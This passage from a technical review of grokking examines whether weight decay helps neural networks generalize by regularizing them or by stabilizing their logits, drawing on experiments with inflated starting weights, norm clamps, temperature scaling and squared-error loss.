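This fits the cases that Barron and colleagues discuss, but they didn't test it by adding or removing LayerNorm with everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a spike moves the network out of its current low-loss region, so training can resume somewhere better. The same may have happened in Truong's fixed-norm network that grokked in float32 but not in float64.

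In either case, spikes are a poor substitute for weight decay. On modular division, Thilak and colleagues found that weight decay led to similar generalization much faster than spikes did, and without the instability. They got similar results by normalizing the output layer's weights and inputs, and suggest that stopping uncontrolled norm growth may matter most. Normalizing limits the logits too, so this result is also compatible with the claim about logit growth.

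### The missing comparison

No one has reported test accuracy for the corrected cross-entropy at λ = 0 on the small training sets where networks normally need weight decay to grok. This is the case that matters most for the rounding claim. Barron and colleagues trained networks with the corrected loss on addition modulo 31 without decay, but they report only the margins of those runs.

The obvious test of the corrected cross-entropy is the setting where Prieto and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113. Without weight decay, their networks stayed at chance even in float64 but grokked with StableMax. If the corrected cross-entropy also led to grokking, rounding would explain why these networks need weight decay, and StableMax's different shape would be unnecessary. If the network stayed at chance, weight decay would have to do something else, such as limit the logits or favour a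 more efficient solution.

The float64 failure suggests that the correction alone may not be enough. The correction would keep gradients accurate up to a margin of about 88, rather than 36.7, but that helps only if the optimizer can still use gradients that small.

A fair test would therefore need a very small ε and an optimizer like LaProp that doesn't square the gradients. Plain gradient descent would be too slow. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

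## Networks started with inflated weights

In modular arithmetic, a network's weights grow as it memorizes. If an experimenter instead starts a network with weights that are too large, it will grok even on ordinary tasks like recognizing handwritten digits, where test accuracy normally rises without a delay. Proponents of both accounts of weight decay cite this result as evidence.

### Why large starting weights cause a delay

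In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues measured the lowest training loss a network can reach at each weight norm. After every step they rescaled the weights to the chosen norm, so training could change only the proportions between them. Plotted against weight norm, the training losses of these networks form the L-shaped curve and the test losses form the U-shaped one. They write w_c for the norm at the bottom of the U.

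A network that starts far above w_c soon finds nearby weights that fit the training set. The training loss is almost flat there, so its gradient barely moves the weights, and weight decay does most of the remaining work. From a starting norm w₀, the norm shrinks as

w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−λt)

and reaches w_c at

t ≈ log(w₀/w_c) / λ

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, weights that are nine times too large take about 2,200 steps to shrink to the right size at λ = 1, and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

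Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to copy another network's outputs from 100 examples. When its initial weights were half their usual size, it generalized quickly at every λ. When they were double their usual size, it failed to generalize at λ = 0, but generalized late at λ = 0.03 and sooner at λ = 1. The time to fit the training set didn't depend on λ, but the time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ.

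On this view, grokking is rare because the norm of standard starting weights is no larger than w_c. Modular addition is an exception because w_c depends on how the network represents the numbers. A norm that works when the numbers are represented as arbitrary symbols is too large once the network has learned an orderly representation.

### Handwritten digits

In their MNIST experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplied its starting weights by a constant, which was 9 when they compared decay strengths. They used AdamW and squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The network fitted its training images quickly, but test accuracy rose much later. This delay did not occur with standard starting weights, and larger training sets shortened or removed it even when the starting weights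 were large.

The time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ for weight decay λ between roughly 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to implicit regularization. A network that predicted a molecular property grokked without weight decay after they tripled its starting weights. The networks on these two tasks seem to have a bias other than weight decay towards generalizing solutions, whereas Xu's modular arithmetic networks showed no sign of one.

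The squared error rules out the stabilizer account's main explanations, softmax collapse and the incentive to keep enlarging the outputs. Weight decay must be helping in some other way, and regularization is one possibility.

The experiment doesn't show that the norm itself is what matters, though. In a three-layer network, weights nine times larger make the outputs about 730 times larger, if we ignore the bias terms. By a rough estimate, this raises the starting outputs from a few hundredths to the tens, while the targets are 0 and 1. Training can correct the outputs on the 1,000 training images and still leave large random errors on other images, which fade as decay shrinks the weights. This fading would also take time proportional to 1/λ. Adam's steps are nine times smaller relative to the weights, so the network changes more slowly. Decay could be helping by shrinking the weights and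 outputs, without favouring a more efficient circuit.

### The same experiment with cross-entropy

Prieto and colleagues argue that the stabilizer account explains grokking on MNIST, using a version trained with cross-entropy loss. They took the setting from *Grokking as Simplification*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, not from *Omnigrok*. They trained on 200 images with starting weights 100 times the usual size, and tracked the share of training examples that had collapsed.

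The collapse rate approached 100% almost from the start. Without weight decay, it eventually reached 100% and the network stopped improving. With decay, the weight norm fell, then the collapse rate did, and test accuracy made a late jump. Prieto and colleagues conclude that decay is necessary here because it relieves the collapse. They also suggest that collapse explains why inflated weights produce weaker grokking with cross-entropy than with squared error. With squared error, test accuracy can climb from chance to nearly the level of training accuracy, which doesn't seem possible with cross-entropy.

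This run can't distinguish between the two accounts, because weight decay lowers the norm, the logits and the collapse rate together. Both accounts predict a late jump in test accuracy.

The main obstacle in this run is probably the size of the logits rather than rounding. Multiplying the weights in three layers by 100 multiplies the logits by about a million, so starting logits of 0.05 become 50,000. Once the network classifies an example correctly, the margin on that example is likely to be in the thousands or more. At a margin of 5,000, the true gradient is around e^(−5,000), which no practical optimizer could use even if the computer stored it exactly. A collapse rate near 100% therefore mostly indicates that the logits are very large.

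Higher precision should make little difference for the same reason. Decay has to shrink the weights about 14-fold to bring a margin of 50,000 below the float32 threshold of 16.6, and 11-fold to bring it below the float64 threshold of 36.7, which takes only about 10% less time. If the jump came much earlier than that in a float64 run, rounding would matter more than this estimate suggests.

### Too little and too much decay

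The *Omnigrok* curves predict that weight decay can also be too strong. Very strong decay drives the weights to zero, and below w_c the network can't fit even its training set. Two studies from 2026 tested a range of decay strengths on modular addition, with ordinary starting weights.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, using 80 of the 100 possible pairs. Ootani counted a run as grokked if its test accuracy ever reached 70%.

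| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The rise to 90% and the fall to zero are too large to be noise, but the difference between the first two rows isn't meaningful. With a threshold of 80%, the rates become 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. The paper reports ten seeds for each strength, which can't produce a rate of 27%. That figure matches a separate experiment at λ = 0.01, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked.

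These runs also had little of the usual delay. Ootani plots an example at λ = 0.1 in which training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy during the transition. The table therefore shows how often a network generalizes but gives little information about how long it takes to do so after memorizing. At λ = 1, accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing digits, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing.

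Ootani also ran the 300-seed experiment on one processor thread and on four, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore changes the tiny rounding errors. This changed whether the network grokked for 49 of the 300 seeds, but the total number of seeds that grokked was similar, at 74 and 81. Ordinary rounding noise can therefore change the outcome of a single run without making grokking more or less likely overall. Switching from float32 to float64 also changes this noise, so precision comparisons based on a few runs should be treated with some caution.

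In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) used 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 97 to train a four-layer network by gradient descent with momentum and a one-layer transformer with AdamW. The table gives the results for three seeds at each weight decay strength, with up to 400,000 steps per run. The delay is the time from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy.

| Optimizer | λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
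|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | | |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | | |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | | |
| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 20,267 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 17,667 |
| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 130,667 |
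| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

With gradient descent, the delay is close to inversely proportional to λ, as the *Omnigrok* formula predicts, until the network abruptly fails at λ = 0.002. With AdamW, this pattern holds up to about λ = 0.5, and stronger decay brings no clear benefit.

Manir and Rupa give λ = 5 as the best value for the transformer, but it was the highest they tried, so they didn't find an upper limit. When they ran five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5.

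The two best values of λ differ by a factor of 5,000, but the actual shrinkage per step differs only about 17-fold. The fraction of each weight removed per step also depends on the learning rate, which was 30 times higher for gradient descent. In the usual implementation, a momentum of 0.9 also increases the effect of the penalty about tenfold. Gradient descent at λ = 0.001 therefore removes about 0.03% of each weight per step, compared with 0.5% for AdamW at λ = 5.

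### Whether failure at high decay favours either account

The *Omnigrok* version of the regularizer account predicts this failure directly. But the stabilizer account can easily explain it too, since any theory would predict that a network stops learning if decay erases its weights.

In Manir and Rupa's gradient descent runs, strong decay prevented memorization too. At λ = 0.002, no network reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. Because these networks failed to fit the training data, we can't infer from them which solution decay favours.

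The sudden cutoff probably comes from depth. The four-layer network also has an embedding and an output layer, so its logits depend on six sets of weights multiplied together. Shrinking them all by 10% cuts the logits by nearly half, if we ignore the bias terms. It also reduces the gradient on each layer by much more than 10%, but the decay term by only 10%. Once decay outweighs the gradient, it can therefore quickly shrink the weights to almost nothing.

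Manir and Rupa offer more direct support for the regularizer account. They measured the weight norm at grokking in six networks, one run each. In the five that were 512 units wide, the root-mean-square weight was about 0.022, although their grokking delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. They take this as evidence for a threshold norm below which the network can generalize.

The evidence for an exact threshold is weak. The transformer's value was 0.025 at λ = 1 and 0.016 at λ = 5, which is a large difference in a network that multiplies several layers together. In every run the norm fell quickly and then levelled off, and grokking came near the end of the fall. Anything that happens late in such a run will happen at a similar norm, whether or not the norm causes it.

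### A late fall in test accuracy

Weight decay also seems to help networks keep generalizing after they have grokked. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, repeated the *Omnigrok* experiment on 1,000 MNIST images with starting weights eight times the usual size. They trained for 10 million steps without weight decay (λ = 0). Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around 1 million. By the end it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

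They then repeated the run with λ = 0.01. Test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak but stayed near that peak for a long time. With their learning rate of 0.0005, this decay would halve a weight every 140,000 steps if no gradient opposed it, so even this small λ has a strong effect over 10 million steps.

The *Omnigrok* curves explain only part of this. Without decay the norm kept growing, which should eventually carry the network out of the range where it generalizes. But test accuracy had also risen while the norm was growing, so the norm alone doesn't predict when the network will generalize. The efficiency explanation of Varma and colleagues doesn't cover the fall in test accuracy either. It relies on weight decay, and their ungrokking experiments moved the network to a smaller training set, whereas here the training set stayed the same.

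Softmax collapse can't be responsible, because Prakash and Martin used squared error. They also used float64, which makes other rounding errors less likely to matter. But they didn't vary the precision, so they haven't ruled out small errors that build up over millions of steps. Adam is another possible cause, since its large steps may keep the weights drifting after the loss is close to zero. Weight decay would limit this drift and so act as a stabilizer, though not by preventing softmax collapse.

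Prakash and Martin link the fall in test accuracy to what they call correlation traps. To find them, they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which should make it look like random noise, and check for unusually large eigenvalues. At the end of training without weight decay, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average. But it had two in the run with weight decay, where test accuracy barely fell, so a few traps aren't enough to ruin generalization.

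Prakash and Martin (2026) say in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, an extended version of the work, that test accuracy falls back to chance. That overstates the fall on MNIST, where chance is about 10%. They also report a late fall in a transformer trained on modular addition, but compared runs with and without weight decay only on MNIST.

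## Holding the weight norm fixed and changing the temperature

The experiments with inflated starting weights can't show whether the norm or the logits delay generalization, because decay shrank both together. To separate the two, a research group in Hanoi first held the norm at a chosen value and measured how long grokking took, then changed the size of the logits without changing the norm.

### Grokking at a fixed norm

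In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 59. The network had an embedding, a hidden layer of 256 units and an output layer. They used AdamW with λ = 1 and counted a network as grokked once its test accuracy reached 90%.

When they let the networks train freely, the norm rose during memorization, peaked near step 340 and then fell. The networks grokked when it had dropped to about 54.6. This value varied by only 1–2% when they changed the training set from 30% to 65% of the pairs, so it looks like the kind of threshold Manir and Rupa had proposed.

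To test this, they rescaled the weights after every step from memorization onward so that the norm equalled ρ × 54.6. They call this procedure a clamp. The table gives median grokking times over 16 seeds at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

| ρ | Weight norm | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
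| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm. A few runs at ρ = 1.30 hadn't grokked by the 30,000-step limit, but all of them did when the group repeated that setting with a limit of 160,000. So a network doesn't have to reach a norm of 54.6 to generalize. That is just the norm a free run happens to have when it generalizes.

A finer sweep at the lower learning rate gave times that closely follow an exponential between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.25:

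T ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the time to grok, though at ρ = 1.30 the networks grokked about 30% sooner than the curve predicts. Four moduli between 41 and 71 gave nearly the same exponent, about 7.5, with each norm measured relative to the norm at which free runs grok. For an attention model without LayerNorm, the exponent was twice as large, and going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 1.15 raised the median time to grok from 6,608 steps to 73,966.

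The norm has to stay at the new value to have this effect. When the group rescaled the weights once and did not hold the norm fixed afterward, it drifted back, and grokking times differed by a factor of only 1.2 between ρ = 0.70 and ρ = 1.30.

The delay law may also help explain why grokking takes longer under weaker decay. At λ = 0.3, free runs grokked at a norm of about 63, or ρ = 1.15. The law predicts that a network held at that norm takes about three times as long as at ρ = 1, close to the 3.3-fold increase expected if time is inversely proportional to λ. The comparison is rough because the norm of a free run keeps changing. The λ = 0.3 runs do count against the group's claim that no setting of weight decay reaches the high norms in their clamped runs, which they based on runs with λ of 1 or more.

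### What the clamp does to weight decay

The clamped runs used AdamW with λ = 1, but a line of algebra that the papers don't give suggests that weight decay did almost nothing in them. Write u for Adam's part of the update, a/(√v + ε), and c for the number that restores the chosen norm. One step followed by the clamp is then

θ ← c[(1 − ηλ)θ − ηu] = c(1 − ηλ)[θ − (η/(1 − ηλ))u]

The factor in front of the last bracket affects only the overall size of the weights, which the clamp sets anyway. The only remaining effect of decay is therefore to raise the learning rate slightly, from η to η/(1 − ηλ). With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the increase is 0.1%. The cancellation is complete because decay and the clamp act on the same three weight matrices and neither changes the biases.

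Once the clamp starts, the networks are effectively training without weight decay but with a fixed norm, and they still generalize. So these networks don't need weight decay to shrink their weights uniformly, as long as something else stops the norm from growing.

The clamp might still have lowered the norm once, when it was first applied. A later experiment by Truong, the first author, addresses this possibility. Truong trained networks freely for 800 steps, after memorization but before grokking, and then continued training from the same saved state in four ways. The table gives the median number of further steps to grok over 12 seeds.

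| Norm after step 800 | Modulo 59 | Modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 13% and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free to fall under weight decay | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Raised by 15% and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

Every run grokked, including the ones whose norm rose and stayed up, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. It does speed grokking up, by a factor of 1.7 modulo 59 and 3.4 modulo 97 compared with a fixed norm. The StableMax runs had already suggested that the norm doesn't need to fall, and these runs show it with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

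Both runs in the last two rows had their weights rescaled after every step, and the one with the higher norm took more than three times as long. Any disturbance from the rescaling therefore can't explain the difference on its own.

This rules out the version of the regularizer account in which the network generalizes only once its weight norm drops to a critical value. It doesn't rule out circuit efficiency, since a network with a fixed norm can lower its loss only by using that norm more efficiently.

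An earlier paper from the same group, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), seems to disagree. None of three seeds grokked when they froze the norm of a one-layer transformer at the moment of memorization, and none grokked when they left the norm free and switched off weight decay. They concluded that the norm has to fall for grokking to occur.

But the weight norm in those runs was frozen at about 109, while the ordinary runs grokked at about 48. If anything like the exponential law holds at norms that high, the delay would be thousands of times longer than normal, and any practical training run would be too short to show whether the model would ever grok. The weights also turned only 10 to 13 degrees after memorization in both sets of failed runs, compared with about 47 degrees by the time the successful runs grokked.

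### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The delay law fits the claim about logit growth and claims about the norm equally well. To tell them apart, Truong kept the clamp and divided the logits by a temperature τ, which changes their size but not the weight norm. The clamp stops the weights from growing to cancel out the temperature, which they could do in Prieto and colleagues' experiment.

Truong measured the logit scale as the average length of the logit vector, after dividing by τ, at the time of grokking. The results modulo 59 were:

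1. At ρ = 1 and τ = 1, the median network grokked after 3,675 steps, with a logit scale of 23.9.
2. Raising the norm by 15% increased the logit scale to 34.3 and the time to 12,600 steps.
3. With the norm still 15% higher, raising τ to 1.3 reduced the time to 6,825 steps, and τ = 1.5 reduced it to 4,700. The logit scales were 26.5 and 23.1.

Interpolating between the last two runs puts the time at about 5,170 steps when the logit scale is back to 23.9. The share of the extra time that disappears is

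(12,600 − 5,170) / (12,600 − 3,675) = 0.83

The same calculation gives 0.89 modulo 97. Most of the effect of the higher norm therefore comes from the larger logits. But even with matching logit scales, the larger network took about 40% longer than the baseline for modulus 59 and about 26% longer for modulus 97.

The temperature acts almost entirely on the delay between memorization and grokking, and raising it does not speed up memorization. Truong recorded when each network memorized the training data, defined as reaching 99% training accuracy. Raising τ from 1 to 1.7 moved memorization from 175 steps to 200, while the delay fell from 12,425 steps to 3,250.

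(The paper's main text puts the start of the clamp before memorization, but its appendix gives step 500, when these networks had already memorized. This doesn't affect the check, because the temperature applied from the beginning. It does mean that the cross-entropy runs can't show whether a higher norm changes memorization.)

### The grid of norms and temperatures

Truong also ran every combination of four norms and three temperatures. In these twelve settings, the logit scale explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, and the norm, added as a second predictor, explained only another 1–2%.

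This analysis uses the logit scale at the moment of grokking, which is a weakness because a network that trains for longer has more time to change its logits. The logit scale could therefore be partly a result of the delay. Truong acknowledges this and bases the causal claim on the temperature runs.

We can avoid this problem by using numbers that Truong chose before training. Because the network multiplies three weight matrices together, multiplying all the weights by ρ multiplies the logits by ρ³, if we ignore the biases and treat the GELU activation like a ReLU. The temperature then divides the logits by τ. The ratio ρ³/τ should therefore predict how large the logits are compared with those of a baseline network whose weights point in the same direction. The table lists Truong's twelve settings in order of this ratio.

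| ρ | τ | ρ³/τ | Steps, modulo 59 | Steps, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 1,088 |
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 0.68 | 1,925 | 1,200 |
| 1.00 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 2,125 | 1,250 |
| 1.10 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 2,475 | 1,425 |
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 0.89 | 3,050 | 1,550 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 3,450 | 1,762 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3,675 | 1,775 |
| 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.02 | 4,600 | 2,100 |
| 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 5,938 | 2,650 |
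| 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.17 | 6,825 | 3,050 |
| 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 8,888 | 4,038 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 1.52 | 12,600 | 6,050 |

Grokking times increase with every row in both columns. The norms rise and fall from row to row, so the norm alone would be a poor predictor of grokking time.

The same reasoning makes the main result less surprising. In the idealized network, once the clamp starts, the norm can affect training only through the ratio ρ³/τ and the effective learning rate, which is lower for larger weights because Adam's steps are smaller relative to them. A temperature of about 1.5 therefore has to undo most of the effect of a 15% larger norm, unless the effect on the learning rate is large. The experiment shows that it is fairly small. At a ratio of about 1, a 10% larger norm lengthened grokking by 25% modulo 59 and 18% modulo 97, whereas it more than doubled grokking time when the logits were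 free to grow with the norm.

Comparing runs with the same weight norm but different temperatures is the important test of the two accounts of weight decay. The selection claim on its own predicts little difference between these runs. But at ρ = 1.15, raising the temperature τ from 1 to 1.7 made grokking 3.7 times faster modulo 59, which is strong evidence that the logit scale controls how quickly grokking happens.

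Changing the temperature at a fixed weight norm gives less evidence about which solution training reaches. Efficiency could still determine that solution, while the logit scale determines how strongly the loss pushes the network toward it.

### Where the logit scale explains less

Truong repeated the temperature test on a transformer without LayerNorm. Raising the norm by 15% increased the time to grok from 1,238 steps to 16,112, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,462, so temperature matters there too. But the logit scale at grokking was lower in the slow run than in the baseline (165 compared with 208), and it didn't fall steadily as the temperature rose. Truong attributes this to erratic logit growth and doesn't calculate a recovery fraction. That seems right, and it means the precise relationship between logit scale and delay holds only for the simpler network.

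Another experiment kept the total norm constant and moved some of it from the embedding to the output layer. Modulo 59, the largest shift cut the median time from 3,962 steps to 1,825, although the logit scale barely changed (24.5 and 24.8). Three of the 12 seeds failed to grok after that shift, so the faster median covers only the successful runs. A smaller shift cut the time to 2,862 steps without any failures. The distribution of the norm between layers evidently matters as well, perhaps because it changes how quickly the embedding can learn.

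The clearest contrast is with squared error, which doesn't reward oversized outputs. The logit scale at grokking stayed near 1 modulo 59 and near 0.6 modulo 97, whatever the temperature. A 15% higher norm still delayed grokking, but by less:

| Loss | Modulus | Steps at ρ = 1 | Steps at ρ = 1.15 | Steps at ρ = 1.15, τ = 1.5 | Extra time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59 | 3,675 | 12,600 | 4,700 | 89% |
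| Cross-entropy | 97 | 1,775 | 6,050 | 2,188 | 90% |
| Squared error | 59 | 1,175 | 2,225 | 1,700 | 50% |
| Squared error | 97 | 850 | 1,412 | 1,150 | 47% |

Truong concludes that the norm works through the logit scale under cross-entropy and through another route under squared error. The difference seems less absolute in the last column, which compares both losses at the same temperature. The temperature removes about half of the effect under squared error, even though the final outputs barely change in size.

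Part of this speedup probably comes from faster memorization. With modulus 97, about two thirds of the time saved between τ = 1 and τ = 1.7 came before the network fitted its training set. The temperature also changes how large the raw outputs must be to match their targets, so it isn't a clean intervention for this loss. The safest conclusion is that a higher norm can slow grokking somewhat even without a softmax, and that cross-entropy makes the effect about twice as large.

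### Rounding at high norms

Rounding can't explain the delay at ρ = 1.15. In Truong's comparison of float32 and float64, no training examples collapsed at this norm, and precision made almost no difference. Grokking still took 3.4 times as long as at ρ = 1.

Large logits can therefore delay generalization considerably even when no gradients round to zero. This is the best available evidence that the logit-growth claim holds independently of collapse, since most of the other interventions that limited the logits also prevented collapse.

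At ρ = 1.25, only the float32 network grokked within 60,000 steps, contrary to the rounding claim. This casts doubt on the upper end of the delay law. Extending the exponential from the float64 time at ρ = 1.15 predicts grokking at about 26,000 steps. The float32 run matches that prediction, at about 25,000, but the float64 run had not grokked after 2.3 times the predicted number of steps. So the curve may look exponential up to 1.25 only because rounding errors sped up the slowest runs, and they could also explain the unexpectedly fast grokking at 1.30. In his follow-up, Truong fits the law only up to 1.15. It is still an open question whether networks always grok eventually at higher norms in accurate arithmetic.

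Barron and colleagues found that correcting the rounding error made grokking faster when weight decay was on. The clamp might explain the difference. If the gradient on a collapsed example suddenly returns and Adam takes a large step, the clamp removes any increase in the norm and leaves only the change in the weights' direction. That change might free a stuck network. This is speculative, but training with the corrected cross-entropy at ρ = 1.25 would test it. If that network also failed to grok by step 60,000, rounding was probably helping the float32 run.

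### How far the results reach

The delay law and the temperature test come from preprints by one group, and nobody outside it appears to have replicated either. Both rely on very small networks. The recovery fractions of 0.83 and 0.89 come from one architecture at two moduli. Their confidence intervals (0.82 to 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.91) account for variation between seeds but not for the uncertainty in interpolating the logit scale.

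LayerNorm also weakens the effect. In an attention model with LayerNorm, the group found that holding the norm of any single set of weights above its usual value slowed grokking by at most a factor of two. We would expect this if the effect depends on the logits, because LayerNorm prevents most of the weights from setting the logit scale.

Two studies from outside the group give partial support. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with its norm held at 0.8 times the usual starting value. Training and test accuracy rose together, with almost no delay. This agrees with the low end of the delay law, but they didn't vary the logits separately.

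*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) instead limits the logits through the design of the network. Its transformer rescales its internal activations at every stage and its output weights to length 1, then multiplies their dot products by 10, so every logit lies between −10 and 10. For modulus 113, this caps the margin at about 15.3, just below the float32 collapse threshold of 16.6.

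On addition, this network generalized after an average of 2,480 epochs without weight decay and 2,400 with it, compared with 54,160 for a standard transformer with LayerNorm. It didn't need weight decay, as the stabilizer account predicts for a network whose logits can't grow. Normalizing only the output weights of the standard transformer didn't remove the delay. Yildirim attributes this to the network still being able to enlarge its internal activations.

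Two of Yildirim's other results make it harder to draw a general conclusion about logits. Forcing the standard transformer to attend equally to every input also removed the delay on addition, without limiting the logits. When the task was composing permutations of five objects, the network with bounded logits fitted its training set but didn't generalize in any of ten runs of 100,000 epochs, while the standard transformer grokked in eight out of ten. Bounding the activations this tightly may have prevented the network from representing the rule. If so, the failure would be weak evidence about logit growth. Testing a milder limit on the logits alone, on the same task, would help settle this.

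## Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy

Squared error adds up the squared differences between the outputs and their targets, which are usually 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Scaling up the outputs therefore lowers the loss only up to a point. If the outputs are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and the first answer is correct, the loss is 0.02. Making the outputs 10% larger lowers it to 0.012, but doubling them raises it to 0.68.

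When squared error is applied directly to the outputs, weight decay has no softmax collapse or runaway logit growth to prevent, so any effect it has on generalization must have another cause. Truong's runs had already suggested this, since a higher norm slowed grokking under squared error too.

### Shallow networks without weight decay

Gromov (2023), Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that grokking may not need regularization, at least in shallow networks trained with squared error. Prieto and colleagues accept these results and attribute them to squared error's fixed targets. But Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, cite Lyu, Jin and colleagues as showing that generalization tends to come much later and less sharply without weight decay.

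These studies attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. When the weights change slightly, each output changes by roughly the sum of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. While the weights stay close to their starting values, these sensitivities barely change, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this lazy training.

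In modular addition, the starting features do not encode that the numbers lie on a circle, so a network in this regime mostly memorizes. It generalizes after its weights have moved far enough to change the features, in a second stage called feature learning.

Multiplying the outputs by a constant α changes how long the lazy stage lasts. With a large α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training set, so the features hardly change.

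Without weight decay, the remaining squared error probably keeps the weights changing after training accuracy reaches 100%, because a network can classify every example correctly while its outputs are still far from their targets. If the output for the correct class is 0.3 and all the others are 0, the classification is right but the squared error is still 0.49. The gradient from that error can keep improving the network's features.

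### Networks with more than one hidden layer

Prieto and colleagues found, however, that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalize without regularization in the same settings. Changing α altered how soon they fitted the training set, but none of the values tried led to grokking.

This is hard to explain if weight decay mainly prevents softmax collapse and logit growth, because squared error already prevents both. The paper does not explain it.

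Rounding in the weight updates could be responsible, since the gradient of squared error shrinks as the training error shrinks. Training the same networks in float64 would test this.

Under squared error, a network can stop learning even without rounding. Once every output equals its target, the gradient is exactly zero, so nothing like margin maximization can continue. A deeper network might fit its targets almost perfectly before it learns useful features, leaving almost no error to learn from. If so, its training loss should be close to zero while its test accuracy is still at chance.

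The evidence for the failure is thin, because Prieto and colleagues show it in a single plot and don't state the exact depth, the number of seeds or the length of training. The experiment is worth repeating with a range of depths and decay strengths, since it is one of the few results that directly challenge a purely numerical explanation.

### Weight decay after the data are fit

Boursier and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression tasks without weight decay. This is hard to reconcile with the results for shallow networks. The claim makes more sense if it applies only to networks that have already reached zero training error, where only weight decay can still change the weights.

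Their theory describes that movement. They study gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

and F is the training loss. When λ is very small, they prove that training has two phases:

1. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. In a large network, such points usually form a continuous surface.
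2. After a time of about 1/λ, weight decay starts to move the weights noticeably along this surface, towards a smaller norm.

The reason is easiest to see on a clock that runs in proportion to λ. With s = λt, the equation becomes

dw/ds = −w − (1/λ)∇F(w)

As λ shrinks, the second term becomes very large wherever the loss has a gradient, so it holds the weights on the surface. The first term can still move them along the surface. This movement takes about the same amount of rescaled time s for any small λ, so in the original time it takes an amount proportional to 1/λ.

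*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for squared error. Musat proves that near the set of zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the loss points almost straight towards or away from the set. The loss therefore keeps the network on the set but barely moves it along the set. Weight decay moves it along, in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest without raising the loss. In small two-layer networks trained on modular addition, the updates matched this direction best while test performance was rising.

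Both results explain how the weights move, but not why the network generalizes. Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem does not imply a lower test loss. The theorem also assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay, which excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly. The theory therefore applies well to squared error but doesn't directly cover the standard grokking experiment.

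### A two-weight example

Musat illustrates the theory with a model that tries to learn addition from only one example, 1 + 1 = 2. It has two weights and gives the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weight decay, it minimizes

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the example perfectly, but the model adds other numbers correctly only at (1, 1). Musat starts the model at (−1, 1).

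We can follow the training by tracking the sum of the weights, s = w₁ + w₂, and their difference, d = w₂ − w₁. For very small steps, these change separately:

ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − 2λs

dd/dt = −2λd

The sum climbs from 0 to nearly 2 within about one unit of time. If λ is small, the difference is still close to its starting value of 2, so the weights are now near (0, 2). With these weights, the model gets 1 + 1 right, but it only doubles the second number, so it outputs 2 for 3 + 1.

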